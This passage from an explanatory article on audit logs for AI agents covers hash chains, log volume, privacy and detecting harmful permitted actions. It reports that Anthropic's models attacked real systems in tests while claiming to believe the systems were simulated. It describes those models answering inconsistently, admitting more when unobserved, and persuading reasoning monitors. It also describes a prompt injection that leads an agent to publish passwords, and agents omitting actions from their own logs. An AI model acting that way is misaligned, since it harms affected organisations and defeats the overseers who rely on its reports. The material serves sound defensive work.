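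The source of each log field matters as much as its content. The gateway can record the tool, arguments, rule and decision because it handled the call. The user's name should come from a verified OAuth token. The list of data sources should come from software that tracks what the agent has read, such as FIDES or Tether, and not from the model. Without such tracking, the record can list the files and pages the agent opened earlier, but it can't show which of them influenced the call.

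### How hash chains reveal changes

An attacker who can edit the log can remove the evidence. On Windows, anyone with SeSecurityPrivilege can clear the security log, so a company that needs to investigate its own administrators should promptly copy events to another computer. Microsoft wants agents' logs to be tamper-evident, meaning people can detect a change even if they can't prevent it.

A common method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different code. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. The log stores a code with each record, calculated from the record and the code before it:

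*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the record, *h*ᵢ is its code and H is the hash function. Because each code depends on the one before it, the last code depends on every record in the log.

A toy version with small numbers shows the effect. Maria's company logs three refunds, of $450, $60 and $120. To calculate each code, it multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the amount and keeps the last three digits, starting from 1. Someone later changes the first refund to $45 to hide a payment:

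| Refund | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| First | 457 | 52 |
| Second | 259 | 424 |
| Third | 933 | 88 |

The second and third refunds are the same as before, but their codes no longer match. If the attacker changes only the amount, anyone who recalculates the codes will notice. (This toy function would be easy to cheat, since many sets of amounts lead to 933. SHA-256 produces a 256-bit code and has no such shortcut.)

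A more careful attacker would recalculate all three codes and store 52, 424 and 88, which makes the log consistent again. The company can detect this only if it has kept the original last code, 933, somewhere the attacker can't change it. It could send the latest code to a separate service every few minutes, or have a separate process sign it with a key that the log's administrators can't use. The saved code would also show if someone deleted the last record, because the shortened log would end in 259.

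The attacker can still alter any records written since the company last saved a code. Saving a code more often shortens that period. A hash chain also can't detect an action that never entered the log, or a record that was false when it was written, so an agent that writes its own log can omit or misreport its actions without the chain revealing it.

### Too much to read

Recording more makes it harder to find what matters. A log with an entry for every system call that AgentBouncer checks would be almost useless to a person without good search tools. Microsoft advises against auditing internal kernel objects unless an administrator knows exactly what to look for. One record per tool call is usually a better starting point, with links to detailed system events for investigators.

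Anthropic's incidents show that harmful behaviour can go unnoticed in a log for months. Anthropic had the transcripts, but nobody monitored the tests in real time. In July, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs, and it found three incidents dating back as far as April. That search missed a set of transcripts, so Anthropic didn't find a fourth incident, from January, until August.

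Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged about 2% of them (9.2 million) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A model can review far more records than people can, but the result depends on whether the initial scan flags the relevant records and whether the model judges them correctly.

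### Private information in the log

A detailed agent log can itself become a valuable target. Windows leaves the command line out of process-creation events by default, and Microsoft warns that turning it on will log the command line of every process in plain text. Some commands contain passwords, so anyone who can read the log may learn them. Agent logs could be much worse, because a full transcript of Maria's assistant would include her customers' contracts and her private messages.

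OpenAI recommends logging the references and decisions an investigator needs while limiting the content. Maria's log could record that her agent read message 1,204 and emailed a 3,000-word document to an outside address, without copying either text. But if somebody later deletes the message, an investigator might not be able to tell what the agent disclosed.

The company can store the full text separately, with stricter access and an expiry date, and put only its hash in the log. It can then delete the text without breaking the chain. But a hash doesn't hide short or predictable content. Anyone who suspects a field contained "approve" or "reject" can hash both words and compare the results with the one in the log, so the company should add a secret random number to such text before hashing it.

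### Permitted actions and stated reasons

Alerts for refused requests would miss the attack on Tom's help page, because Windows and the gateway both allowed the write. In Anthropic's incidents, the two affected organisations the company could reach had not detected the break-ins themselves. To catch such harm, somebody has to look for suspicious combinations of permitted actions, such as reading a password file and then writing to a public page. By the time somebody notices, the passwords may already be public, and Tom can only remove them from the page and change them.

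An agent's own explanation may not be enough to establish why it acted. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It based this largely on the models' written reasoning, and in September it acknowledged that the models' statements about their beliefs were not enough evidence for such a firm conclusion.

Anthropic tested the explanation by editing the evidence in the original transcript and rerunning Mythos 5 from those points. When there were clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed each tool result, without the earlier context, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to interpret the results as coming from real systems. When Anthropic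 questioned the model afterwards, it answered inconsistently and admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

These tests show that an agent's stated reason can be a poor guide to what would change its behaviour. They don't prove what the model believed, and Anthropic describes its evidence from the model's internal activity as weak. Stated reasons can also mislead automated reviewers. One set of new monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour in its tests.

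An agent's explanation may still help an investigator decide where to look, so it is worth keeping in a field clearly marked as the agent's own statement. It shouldn't replace the reason the gateway records. Windows likewise fills in the "access reason" from the ACL entry it applied, not from the program that made the request. For Tom's help page, the agent might say it was adding useful server information for visitors, while the data sources would show that it had just read an attacker's instruction to add it.
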